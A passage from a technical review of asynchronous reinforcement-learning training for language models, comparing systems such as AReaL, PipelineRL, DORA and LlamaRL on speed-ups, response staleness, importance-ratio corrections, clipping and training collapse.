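Selecting for large reward differences could also amplify the effect of the reward model's biases on the policy. If the reward model scores long answers higher, a prompt whose responses vary in length will tend to have a wide range of scores, even when the answers are equally good. A filter based on score differences would keep that prompt and discard others whose responses are similar in length, so a larger share of training would teach the policy to write longer answers.

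## What is gained by generating and training at the same time?

Developers can also train asynchronously, with one group of processors generating responses continuously while another updates the policy. The policy then learns from responses from a slightly older version of itself.

### A timeline

The simplest form generates one batch ahead:

| Period | Generating processors | Training processors |
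|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 0 writes batch 1 | Idle |
| 2 | Version 0 writes batch 2 | Train on batch 1, producing version 1 |
| 3 | Version 1 writes batch 3 | Train on batch 2, producing version 2 |
| 4 | Version 2 writes batch 4 | Train on batch 3, producing version 3 |

From the third period onwards, every batch is one update old when the policy learns from it. If generation takes $T_g$ and the rest of the step takes $T_t$, the speed-up over a synchronous run on the same two groups is

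$$\frac{T_g+T_t}{\max(T_g,\,T_t)} \le 2.$$

Lu and Luo's method of starting the update early has the same limit, but the processors that generate responses must stop at the end of each batch until the new weights arrive.

The formula assumes that the synchronous run uses separate groups too, whereas many synchronous systems use time-sharing. Suppose a step needs $W_g$ processor-seconds of generation and $W_t$ of training, and both divide perfectly among $P$ processors. With time-sharing, the step takes $(W_g+W_t)/P$. If an asynchronous system gives $p$ processors to generation, its step takes

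$$\max\left(\frac{W_g}{p},\; \frac{W_t}{P-p}\right) \;\ge\; \frac{W_g+W_t}{P}.$$

Generating and training at the same time would save nothing if processors could alternate between the two without waste. It saves time in practice because processors that alternate have to wait for stragglers, handle batches that are too small, and switch between two programs.

### How well does RLHF tolerate older responses?

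Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test with a learned reward model in *Asynchronous RLHF*. Before timing anything, they measured how much worse a policy performs when it learns from its own older responses.

The experiments used Pythia models, starting with one of 410 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. In place of human judges, a larger "gold" reward model labelled the preference data for the reward model used in training and measured how often the policy's summaries beat human-written ones. In each round, the policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates and was updated $N$ times before generating more. Every run had 256 updates, so $N=1$ meant 256 rounds of generation and $N=64$ meant four.

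With PPO, the win rate fell as $N$ rose, although $N=1$ and $N=2$ gave similar results. All the runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so older responses seemed only to slow the policy's progress along it.

Online DPO tolerated old responses better than PPO or RLOO, a simpler method that uses other responses to the same prompt as its baseline. PPO was the best method at $N=1$, but both it and RLOO deteriorated quickly as $N$ increased. Online DPO was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Supervised training on the better of two responses also did poorly with old data, so having two responses to choose from does not explain DPO's advantage. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from contrasting the chosen response with the rejected one. This explanation may be incomplete, because they describe RLOO in their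 appendix as also comparing two responses.

Larger policies were also more tolerant of old responses. For the policy with 2.8 billion parameters, even the run at $N=64$ ended close to the best result, while the results for the smallest policy were widely scattered. With a larger reward model, the policy reached the same win rate at a lower KL divergence but was no more tolerant of old responses.

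### How much time did asynchronous RLHF save?

Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran generation and training at the same time, so the model trained on responses generated one update earlier. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a chatbot on eight H100 processors, and a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) on four L40S processors. Each time, one processor generated responses and the rest trained the model. The chatbot's win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to human-written ones.

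| Run | Synchronous, minutes | Asynchronous, minutes | Speed-up | Result, synchronous | Result, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO (main text) | 230 | 142 | 1.62 | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| The same runs (appendix) | 213 | 154 | 1.38 | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Chatbot, PPO | 507 | 446 | 1.14 | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| GSM8K, online DPO | 218 | 129 | 1.69 | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The paper calls the online DPO runs 38% faster for the chatbot and 68% faster on GSM8K, but the 38% is a reduction in time, from 230 minutes to 142, while the 68% is an increase in speed. The chatbot's times in the main text amount to a speed-up of 1.62. However, the appendix gives a different pair of times for the chatbot, and its measured step times support the lower speed-up of 1.38.

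Those step times also show how far the actual speed-up falls short of the prediction. In the synchronous chatbot run, generation took 21 seconds and training 33, so the formula predicts a speed-up of 54/33, or 1.64. When the two phases ran together, generation slowed to 26 seconds and training to 39. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time needed to pass responses and weights between the processors, and to a restriction in Python that lets only one thread run at a time. On GSM8K, the phases took almost the same time, 12.2 and 12.8 seconds, but for similar reasons the speed-up was 1.69 instead of nearly 2.

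The synchronous baseline was also weak, because it left one group of processors idle at all times. If both phases of the GSM8K run had divided perfectly among all four processors, the synchronous step would have taken

$$\frac{12.2}{4} + \frac{3 \times 12.8}{4} \approx 12.7 \text{ seconds},$$

which is less than the 15.1 seconds of the asynchronous step. No real system would divide the work that well, but Noukhovitch and colleagues themselves expect well-optimised synchronous libraries to outperform their setup.

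In the summarisation runs, the asynchronous version generated responses with vLLM, while the synchronous one used Hugging Face's transformers library, which was 12 times slower in a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The reported 25% gain for the largest policy therefore combines the effects of overlapping generation with training and using a faster inference engine.

### What can the waiting side do?

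When generation and training run on separate groups of processors and one takes longer, the other group is idle part of the time. When generation was slower, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the idle time to make two or three updates from each batch. The two smaller policies then reached a higher win rate from the same number of responses. But policies of every size moved further from their starting point to reach a given win rate.

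In the summarisation runs with 2.8 billion parameters, training took twice as long as generation, so there was time to generate four responses to each prompt instead of two. The policy trained on the best and the worst of the four, which roughly doubled the reward gap within each pair. After halving both the learning rate and the number of updates, the researchers reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as with synchronous training. The total number of responses stayed the same, since there were twice as many per prompt but half as many updates.

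This again raised the KL divergence at a given win rate, although by less in larger models. The extra divergence could still be harmful when win rates are equal, because the gold model only compares summaries with reference summaries, and its win rate might not reflect other changes in the policy's behaviour.

### Where do speed-ups above two come from?

Running one batch ahead still leaves each batch waiting for its longest response. If the system allows responses to be several updates old, a straggler can keep running while the policy learns from others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, analyse this for ROLL Flash, a training system from the Chinese company Alibaba. If $L$ is the time to write the longest response and $\alpha$ is the greatest permitted staleness, their limits on the step time are

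$$T_{\text{sync}} \le \frac{W_g+W_t}{P} + L, \qquad T_{\text{async}} \le \frac{W_g+W_t}{P} + \frac{L}{\alpha+1}.$$

The asynchronous limit assumes the best division of processors between generation and training. Its first term is the same as in the synchronous limit, since overlapping the two jobs does not reduce the total work. The saving comes from spreading the time for the longest response over $\alpha+1$ steps.

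Suppose the work itself takes 40 seconds and the longest response takes 60. Synchronous training then takes at most 100 seconds. Asynchronous training takes at most 70 seconds with a staleness of one and 60 with a staleness of two. With no restriction on staleness, this upper limit approaches 40 seconds, a 2.5-fold speed-up over the synchronous limit. Because these are upper limits on time, the actual speed-ups could be larger or smaller.

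Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 40 processors, with 24 for training and 16 for generation. Allowing a staleness of one made training 1.28 times as fast as synchronous training, and allowing two made it 1.64 times as fast. Allowing more than two did not help further. Elsewhere, the paper gives a speed-up of nearly 2 for the best division of 40 processors, but lists that division as 16 for training and 24 for generation, so it is unclear which arrangement was better.

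The gain grew with the number of processors, as expected from the limits. On 128 processors, asynchronous training was 2.13 times as fast as plain synchronous training for the reasoning model and 2.24 times as fast for a base model, whose responses were shorter but varied more in length. Some of the gain came from distributing individual responses more evenly among the processors, which also speeds up synchronous training. Asynchronous training was 2.72 times as fast on tasks in a simulated household and 1.81 times as fast on software repair.

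### What happens to unfinished responses?

If training doesn't wait for slow responses, some will be unfinished whenever new weights arrive. One solution is to save the partial responses and continue them later. Training for Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, divided long responses across several steps this way, but generation and training still took turns on the same processors. OPPO defers slow responses in a similar way.

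*AReaL*, from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, combines partial responses with asynchronous training. When new weights arrive, the generating processors interrupt every response, discard its KV cache, rebuild the cache with the new weights and continue writing. To limit staleness, the system restricts how far generation can run ahead. If $n$ counts all the responses requested so far, including the next one, $B$ is the batch size and $i$ the number of updates made, the system starts a response only if

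$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i+\eta.$$

With a batch size of 512, ten completed updates and $\eta=4$, $n$ can reach 7,680 responses. The first ten updates used 5,120, so up to 2,560 responses, or five batches, can be in progress or waiting. With $\eta=0$, only one batch can be in progress or waiting, and training becomes synchronous. If $\eta$ is small, a few very long responses can still hold up generation, so AReaL recommends a large value.

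"AReaL: A Large-Scale Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning System for Language Reasoning" reports that generating and training at the same time made training up to 2.77 times as fast as in synchronous systems with the same number of processors. The experiments covered mathematics and programming, with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

After every update, *PipelineRL* briefly pauses generation to load the new weights, then continues each response from the next token, reusing the old keys and values instead of rebuilding the cache. A single response can therefore contain tokens from many versions of the model, and the longer it takes to write, the older its first tokens are by the end. If a response takes 50 seconds and an update takes five, the first tokens end up about ten updates old, while the last are almost current.

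Keeping the old cache after a weight update seems to do little harm. PipelineRL replaced the weights up to 32 times during responses of up to 2,048 tokens, then measured the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and that of the latest policy. The divergence was only slightly larger with the old cache than with a rebuilt one. It was larger still for responses written entirely by an old version of the model.

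In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, using 48 H100 GPUs for generation and 80 for training. The model reached the same reward about twice as fast as with synchronous training at 32 updates per round of generation, the highest number that remained stable. But they estimated the speed of synchronous training from a smaller setup, correcting for the difference in hardware, so the factor of two is less certain than if they had measured it directly on 128 GPUs.

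### Letting the old version finish

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *DORA*. Their system, from the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions of the policy running, and the version that starts a response also finishes it. New prompts go mainly to the latest version. The system can move a response to another processor with the same weights without rebuilding the response's KV cache.

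DORA keeps at most $K$ versions of the model and retires the oldest only after collecting all of its responses, so an exceptionally long response could still cause a delay. Old versions also occupy processors while they finish their last few responses, so DORA continually reassigns processors to whichever version has the most work. Without this reassignment, generation with a 560-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as long as in synchronous training.

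With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 128 processors, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as Meituan's own synchronous system. It was only 1.11 times as fast as continuing partial responses with new weights. DORA was 2.6 times as fast as the synchronous mode of Slime, an open-source library, so the reported gain depends partly on the quality of the baseline. Generation alone was up to 8.2 times as fast, but the rest of the training step limited the overall gain.

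DORA's training reward stayed close to that of synchronous training over 100 steps. The reward ended lower both with partial responses and with the simple method of generating one batch ahead. The age of the responses alone can't explain the lower reward from generating one batch ahead, because DORA allowed responses up to three updates old. That result also differs from Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that responses one update old worked as well as fresh ones, although they used different tasks and algorithms.

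Meituan used DORA on 4,096 processors to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model with about 560 billion parameters. Responses were up to 64,000 tokens long. Generation was 3.6 times as fast as in Meituan's synchronous system on mathematics and reasoning with tools, and up to 6.2 times as fast on tasks that required multi-step actions. Hu and colleagues do not report a speed-up for the whole training step at that scale.

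### Why are the gains so large for very large models?

The largest speed-up comes from Meta's *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports steps 10.7 times as fast as a synchronous baseline for a 405-billion-parameter model on the same number of H100s. Its results for different settings show that most of the gain did not come from overlap alone. LlamaRL could also use different numbers of processors per copy of the model for generation and training, whereas the baseline used the same number for both.

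| Model | System | Processors per copy, training | Processors per copy, generation | Step time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Synchronous | 8 | 8 | 22.5 s | – |
| | LlamaRL | 8 | 8 | 12.2 s | 1.8 |
| | LlamaRL | 8 | 1 | 8.9 s | 2.5 |
| 70B | Synchronous | 8 | 8 | 82.3 s | – |
| | LlamaRL | 8 | 8 | 26.2 s | 3.1 |
| | LlamaRL, 8-bit generation | 8 | 4 | 20.7 s | 4.0 |
| 405B | Synchronous | 64 | 64 | 635.8 s | – |
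| | LlamaRL | 32 | 32 | 240.8 s | 2.6 |
| | LlamaRL | 16 | 16 | 100.5 s | 6.3 |
| | LlamaRL, 8-bit generation | 16 | 8 | 59.5 s | 10.7 |

For the 405-billion-parameter model, spreading each copy over 16 processors instead of 32 made LlamaRL 2.4 times as fast. Using 8-bit weights and eight processors per copy for generation made it a further 1.7 times as fast. Large models gain more from such changes because splitting a copy over many processors requires a lot of communication.

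The synchronous baseline also had to hold the training data and the KV caches in the same memory. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each group of eight processors generated at most 16 responses at a time, although a single H100 holding only the weights has room for hundreds of short ones. Moving the training data out of memory during generation would have allowed larger batches.

Wu and colleagues prove that their asynchronous system can always be faster than a synchronous system in which generation and training share one layout and one pool of memory. The proof does not cover systems such as HybridFlow, which rearrange the model between the two phases. A comparison with one of those would show more clearly what asynchronous training adds.

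LlamaRL took 1.2 seconds to move the weights between the two groups for the 70-billion-parameter model and 2.3 seconds for the 405-billion-parameter one. OpenRLHF took 112 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues compared the quality of asynchronous and synchronous training only for the 8-billion-parameter model, where the results were about equal, so they did not test quality in this way for the models with the largest speed-ups.

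### How do developers divide the processors?

Ideally, both groups would take equally long, so each would get processors in proportion to its work. The actual divisions vary widely.

| System | Policy | Generation | Training | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 8B, chatbot | 1 | 7 | 13% |
| | 1B, GSM8K | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| PipelineRL | 7B, mathematics | 48 | 80 | 38% |
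| LlamaRL | 70B, mathematics, 8-bit generation | 120 | 136 | 47% |
| | 405B, mathematics, 8-bit generation | 512 | 512 | 50% |

Lu and Luo's split favoured generation the most, at 4:1. Most of these generation shares are lower than synchronous runs would suggest, since generation usually takes more than half of the step in those runs. This is probably because much of that time is spent waiting for the last responses to finish, whereas a separate generation group with a steady supply of new prompts can keep working. Responses in chat training are also short, averaging about 290 tokens in Noukhovitch and colleagues' chatbot runs.

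### How common is asynchronous training now?

By 2026, asynchronous training was the usual design in open-source software for large training runs. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) compares 16 libraries, and only one generates a whole batch before training on it. Four generate one batch ahead of training, nine allow several batches to wait in a queue of limited size, and two set no fixed limit. Hugging Face's own library, TRL, was still synchronous in March 2026, but the company was developing an asynchronous version.

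Permitted staleness has also grown. The Allen Institute for AI used one-step asynchronous training for Tülu 3, an open model. Its library, open-instruct, still runs one step ahead by default, but Hugging Face gives a limit of eight steps for production runs.

Libraries handle unfinished responses differently. PipelineRL keeps generating while the weights change, and open-instruct can do the same. Three libraries stop unfinished responses and resume or retry them with the new weights. Several others, including the current version of AReaL, finish the responses in progress before accepting new prompts. Hugging Face counts seven that still wait for a whole batch. Waiting matters less for chat, where responses are shorter. Hugging Face estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 generates 512 responses of 2,000 tokens in about three minutes, whereas a 32-billion-parameter model needs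 3.7 hours for responses of 32,000 tokens.

*ReFlow* (2026) points out that processors in asynchronous systems still sit idle when the staleness limit is too low to hide the delay from the longest responses, while a higher limit can make training unstable. Responses also become more stale after generation, while they wait in the queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) proposes PACE, a filter that discards more responses when the queue is full and chooses them by how outdated they are. On mathematics, PACE gave better validation results than asynchronous training without a filter, while keeping most of the time savings.

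## How old can responses be before training suffers?

Asynchronous training saves the most time when generation can run several updates ahead, but the policy then learns from responses that it might no longer generate. Developers can correct part of the resulting error. The correction works only up to a certain response age, which depends on the loss, the learning rate and the software. Researchers disagree widely about this limit.

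### Why do old responses bias the update?

The policy gradient is an average over responses sampled from the current policy. In a batch from an older version, some kinds of response are too common and others too rare.

Suppose the policy used an analogy in half of its explanations of why the sky is blue when it generated a batch, and now uses one in 80% of them. Explanations with an analogy score 2 and the others score 1. The current policy's average score is 1.8, but the batch average is 1.5. An algorithm that uses the batch average as its baseline gives each explanation with an analogy an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.2, so it keeps strongly reinforcing analogies after the policy has mostly learned to use them.

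Importance ratios correct for this. If $\mu$ is the version that wrote the responses, then for any quantity $f(y)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,f(y)\big], \qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

In the example, the ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 with an analogy and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 without one. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.8, the correct value. The correction is exact on average, provided the old version could have written every response the current one might write.

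### Why is the exact correction unstable?

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its importance ratio is the product of the token ratios. If every token in a 1,000-token response is just 1% more probable than before, the response's ratio is

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000.$$

If every token has a ratio of 0.99, the result is about 1/23,000. A single response can therefore outweigh the rest of the batch.

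The token ratios don't all have to lean the same way. Suppose their logarithms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the response's ratio has a variance of 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted responses that would give an equally precise average. For $n$ responses it is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} \approx n\,e^{-2.5},$$

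so a batch of 512 is worth about 42 responses. With 300-token responses, closer to the length of a chat answer, it would be worth about 242. *Stable Asynchrony* reports this problem on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks: a few stale responses dominated the updates, and a falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients.

PPO and GRPO therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio, which makes the update much less noisy. In the first example, the last token gets a weight of 1.01 instead of 21,000. The update is still biased, because these ratios correct the choice of the next token but not the probability of reaching the text before it (*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

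### Clipping and truncation

Single-token ratios can also be extreme. If the old version gave a token a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 60%, the ratio is 6. PPO's clipping ignores a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction that the advantage favours. *LlamaRL* instead caps the ratio from above and never ignores a token:

$$\min(\rho_t,\, c)\; A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

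The table shows the weight each rule gives a token before multiplying by the advantage.

| Ratio and advantage | No clipping | PPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Cap of $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, positive | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 6, negative | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1, positive | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1, negative | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

PPO's rule does not limit a large ratio when the advantage is negative, so one token from a bad response can still have a large effect. A cap limits the ratio whether the advantage is positive or negative, but lowering it reduces noise and adds bias. Meta's team found that caps between 2 and 10 generally worked well and relieved much of the instability in large runs. They report that, with the cap, staleness made a negligible difference to quality, and that the cap worked better than PPO's two-sided clipping in early tests.

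### Moving the anchor of the clip

Clipping has a particular drawback with old data. It keeps the policy close to the version that wrote the responses, even if the policy has since become much better. *AReaL* separates the two roles of the old policy. The version that wrote the response, $\pi_{\text{behav}}$, supplies the correction for staleness, while a recent version, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, is the anchor for clipping:

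$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\big(u_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)\right], \qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10% when the old version generated it, 15% just before the current training step, and 16% now. In ordinary PPO, the ratio is 1.6, so the token has no effect on the update. With the new anchor, $u_t$ is only 1.07, so the token still contributes, with a total weight of 1.5 × 1.07 = 1.6. The objective also works for responses that several versions generated in turn, since each token can use the probability from the version that generated it.

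AReaL's developers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which scored 29.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 84.3% on MATH-500 before training.

| Maximum staleness, in steps | AIME, ordinary PPO | AIME, separate anchor | MATH-500, ordinary PPO | MATH-500, separate anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
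| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

With the separate anchor, the policy kept 92% of its improvement on AIME under a limit of eight steps and 60% with no limit. Ordinary PPO did worst at a staleness of 4, where it ended below its starting point, and did better at 8 and 16. This pattern is hard to explain by response age alone. Each setting was run only once, with the same random seed, so the run at 4 may have become unstable.

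The separate anchor requires an extra forward pass to compute the probabilities under $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. *A-3PO* (Li, Wu and Shen, 2025) proposes approximating these probabilities to avoid the extra pass.

### Discarding old responses

Developers can also discard responses that exceed an age limit, but this favours short responses, because long ones take longer to generate and more updates pass before they are ready. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026) found this bias in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*. They prefer to discard the oldest groups of responses only when the queue is full, which has almost no such bias.

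Dong and colleagues, who work at the company Applied Compute, also derived a formula for the average staleness. If generation is slower than training, it is

$$\text{staleness} \approx \frac{CM}{B} + v,$$

where $C$ is the number of responses in progress, $B$ the number per update, $M$ the average length of the longest response in a group divided by the average length of all responses, and $v$ the speed of generation relative to training. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, $C$ was 120, $B$ was 240, $M$ was 1.42 and $v$ was 0.63. The formula gives 1.34, and they measured 1.26. Average length doesn't appear in it, because longer responses also make each update take longer. Short chat answers therefore don't automatically make the data fresher, but more even lengths or larger batches do.

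### When does training collapse?

A limit on response age counts updates but ignores their size, which depends on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both response age and the learning rate. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using GRPO with no added correction for staleness. The generating processors received new weights every $S$ updates, so responses were up to $S-1$ updates old.

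The table gives the number of updates before the reward suddenly collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

| Interval $S$ | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

If $\eta$ is the learning rate, every run with $S\eta$ up to $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run with $S\eta$ of at least $3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed. The largest stable learning rate was therefore roughly proportional to $1/S$. Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate:

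$$t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}.$$

If a developer refreshes the generator every 32 updates and uses a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$, training collapses after 160 updates. Halving the learning rate only delays the collapse to update 320, because $S\eta$ is still too high at $3.2\times10^{-6}$. The reward is still healthy at update 300, so a run stopped then would look stable. At $8\times10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model remained stable for about 1,400 updates, whereas an unstable run would have collapsed at update 400 according to the formula.

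The unstable runs with the larger Llama model often improved on both training and test problems before losing those gains, so a rising reward does not show that a run is stable. The similarity between successive gradients didn't provide an early warning either. Near the stability limit, it fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the time of the collapse.

Song and colleagues' explanation starts from how far the policy can move between refreshes, which is proportional to $S\eta$. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the error from stale data is at most proportional to this distance. If the error pushes the policy further in the direction it is already moving, it can sustain a drift across refreshes. The optimizer keeps the size of each update roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the drift reaches the point of collapse when the learning rates, summed over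 updates, reach a fixed total. The proof bounds the size of the error, but the claim that the error reinforces the movement is an additional assumption.

The inverse relationship is also less precise than it appears in the table. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the highest stable learning rate was between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$ at $S=8$, and between $8\times10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ at $S=32$, so making the interval four times as long lowered the limit by a factor of between 2 and 6.25. The team recorded collapse times by generator version, which makes them multiples of $S$, so runs with the same recorded time can have collapsed up to 32 updates apart. Most settings had one run, although three seeds gave the same collapse times for the 3-billion-parameter model at $S=32$.

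In a check on Qwen3-8B at $S=16$, collapse times were also inversely proportional to the learning rate, but they were twice as long, at 64, 128 and 320 updates. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, training was stable for about 800 updates. These results support the rule about timing, but they don't test the rule about $S$ because the check used only one interval.

The main sweep also has no run with $S=1$. At the two highest learning rates, every run collapsed at the same time regardless of the interval, so the learning rate might have been too high even for fresh responses. The effect of staleness is clearer at the two lower rates, where runs were stable at some intervals but not others.

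### Can a different loss use much older responses?

In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) trained policies only on responses at least 256 updates old, except at the start, when they used responses from the original model. Ordinary GRPO learned less well from these responses than from fresh ones. When they removed clipping, the policy at first did much better, sometimes as well as with fresh responses, so the old responses evidently still contained useful information. But the policy later collapsed.

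Clipping seems to discard some of that information. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it removed 1.22% of tokens when the data was old and 0.05% when it was nearly fresh. These percentages are small, but tokens with extreme ratios tend to be those where the policy was undecided, including words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify" that often begin a new step of reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues' method, M2PO, looks at the whole batch before removing anything. It considers the tokens that PPO's rule could clip and computes

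$$M_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\log \rho_i)^2.$$

If $M_2$ exceeds 0.04, the software removes the tokens with the largest values, one at a time, until the average falls to 0.04 or below. Squaring prevents ratios above and below 1 from cancelling out.

In a batch of 100 tokens with positive advantages, 90 might have a ratio of 1.05, nine a ratio of 1.3 and one a ratio of 10. PPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$ would ignore the ten tokens with ratios above 1.2. For M2PO, the average squared log ratio would be 0.061, almost entirely because of the token with a ratio of 10. Removing that token lowers the average to 0.008, so the other 99 stay in the update.

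The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems.

| Policy | GRPO, nearly fresh | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

M2PO trained on old responses matched or nearly matched GRPO trained on fresh ones on every model, but some of its advantage could come from a better loss rather than from tolerating staleness. Zheng and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using M2PO with responses of different ages. Accuracy at first rose a little more slowly with older responses, but ended at nearly the same level for every age from 0 to 256.

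They tested every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks. This makes all the scores somewhat optimistic and could hide a decline late in training. However, the training reward reported for the largest model stayed close to that of the fresh run.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also finds useful information in old responses. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning. The paper traces later collapses to negative-advantage tokens that already have very low probability under the current policy, and to the text that follows them. Lowering the probability of these tokens further does little to improve the policy's usual answers, and the text after them continues from a point the policy rarely reaches.

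### Why do the studies disagree?

Noukhovitch and colleagues found that responses one update old worked as well as fresh ones, but Yan and colleagues reported harm at a staleness of five in their work on OPPO. Lanchantin and colleagues could wait 100 updates before refreshing the generator when training on mathematics, but not when training on everyday requests.

| Study | Loss | Learning rate | Age, in updates | Result |
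|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | GRPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0–7 | Collapse after 32 updates |
| Zheng and colleagues | GRPO | $10^{-6}$ | 256–259 | 2.6–10.6 points lower |
| | M2PO | $10^{-6}$ | 256–259 | 0.5 points lower to 3.6 higher |
| *AReaL* | PPO, separate anchor | $2\times10^{-5}$ | Up to about 35 | 1 point lower on AIME |

Part of the confusion comes from measuring staleness in different units. Song and colleagues count single updates, while AReaL counts training steps of four updates each, so a staleness of eight in AReaL means about 32 updates.

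Changing only the loss removed most of the damage from stale responses in both AReaL's and M2PO's tests. But training broke down early when Zheng and colleagues tried AReaL's loss on Llama-3.2-3B at a staleness of 256.

But the loss can't explain why plain GRPO collapsed with responses at most seven updates old in one study and only lost accuracy at 256 in another, at the same learning rate. Model size doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because both studies included a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The cause may lie in batch size, the KL penalty or the software. If Song and colleagues' threshold applied everywhere, Zheng and colleagues' GRPO runs would have exceeded it by a factor of 80, and AReaL's by a factor of about 200. For now, the rule that $S$ and $\eta$ trade off against each other seems more useful than the specific threshold,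 which Song and colleagues themselves say depends on the setup.

The length of a test also matters. Hu and colleagues compared DORA's reward with that of synchronous training over only 100 steps, but some runs in Song and colleagues' sweep looked healthy for longer than that before they collapsed.

There is better evidence that old responses degrade training than that they make it collapse. *BAPO* (2025) reports that, under GRPO, older data made training less stable and caused the policy's outputs to lose variety faster. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), GRPO and two related algorithms each reached lower accuracy after 1,600 updates with 16 updates per batch than with 4.

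Allowing responses to be many steps old may add little speed beyond what one step provides. In AReaL's tests on eight processors, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, allowing responses to be one step old raised throughput from 27,100 to 47,800 tokens per second. Allowing 16 steps raised it only to 52,000. The benefit of going beyond one or two steps would probably be even smaller with shorter chat responses.

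### Different probabilities from the same weights

The inference engine and the training program round their calculations differently, so even a response from the newest weights may not be strictly on-policy.

Most language models use BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. Just above 256, it can represent only every second whole number, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Inference engines and training programs add numbers in different orders and round at different points. They often keep more digits for intermediate sums, but small differences remain and build up through the model's layers and over the response.

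The importance ratio can include this mismatch. For a token that the engine wrote with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$,

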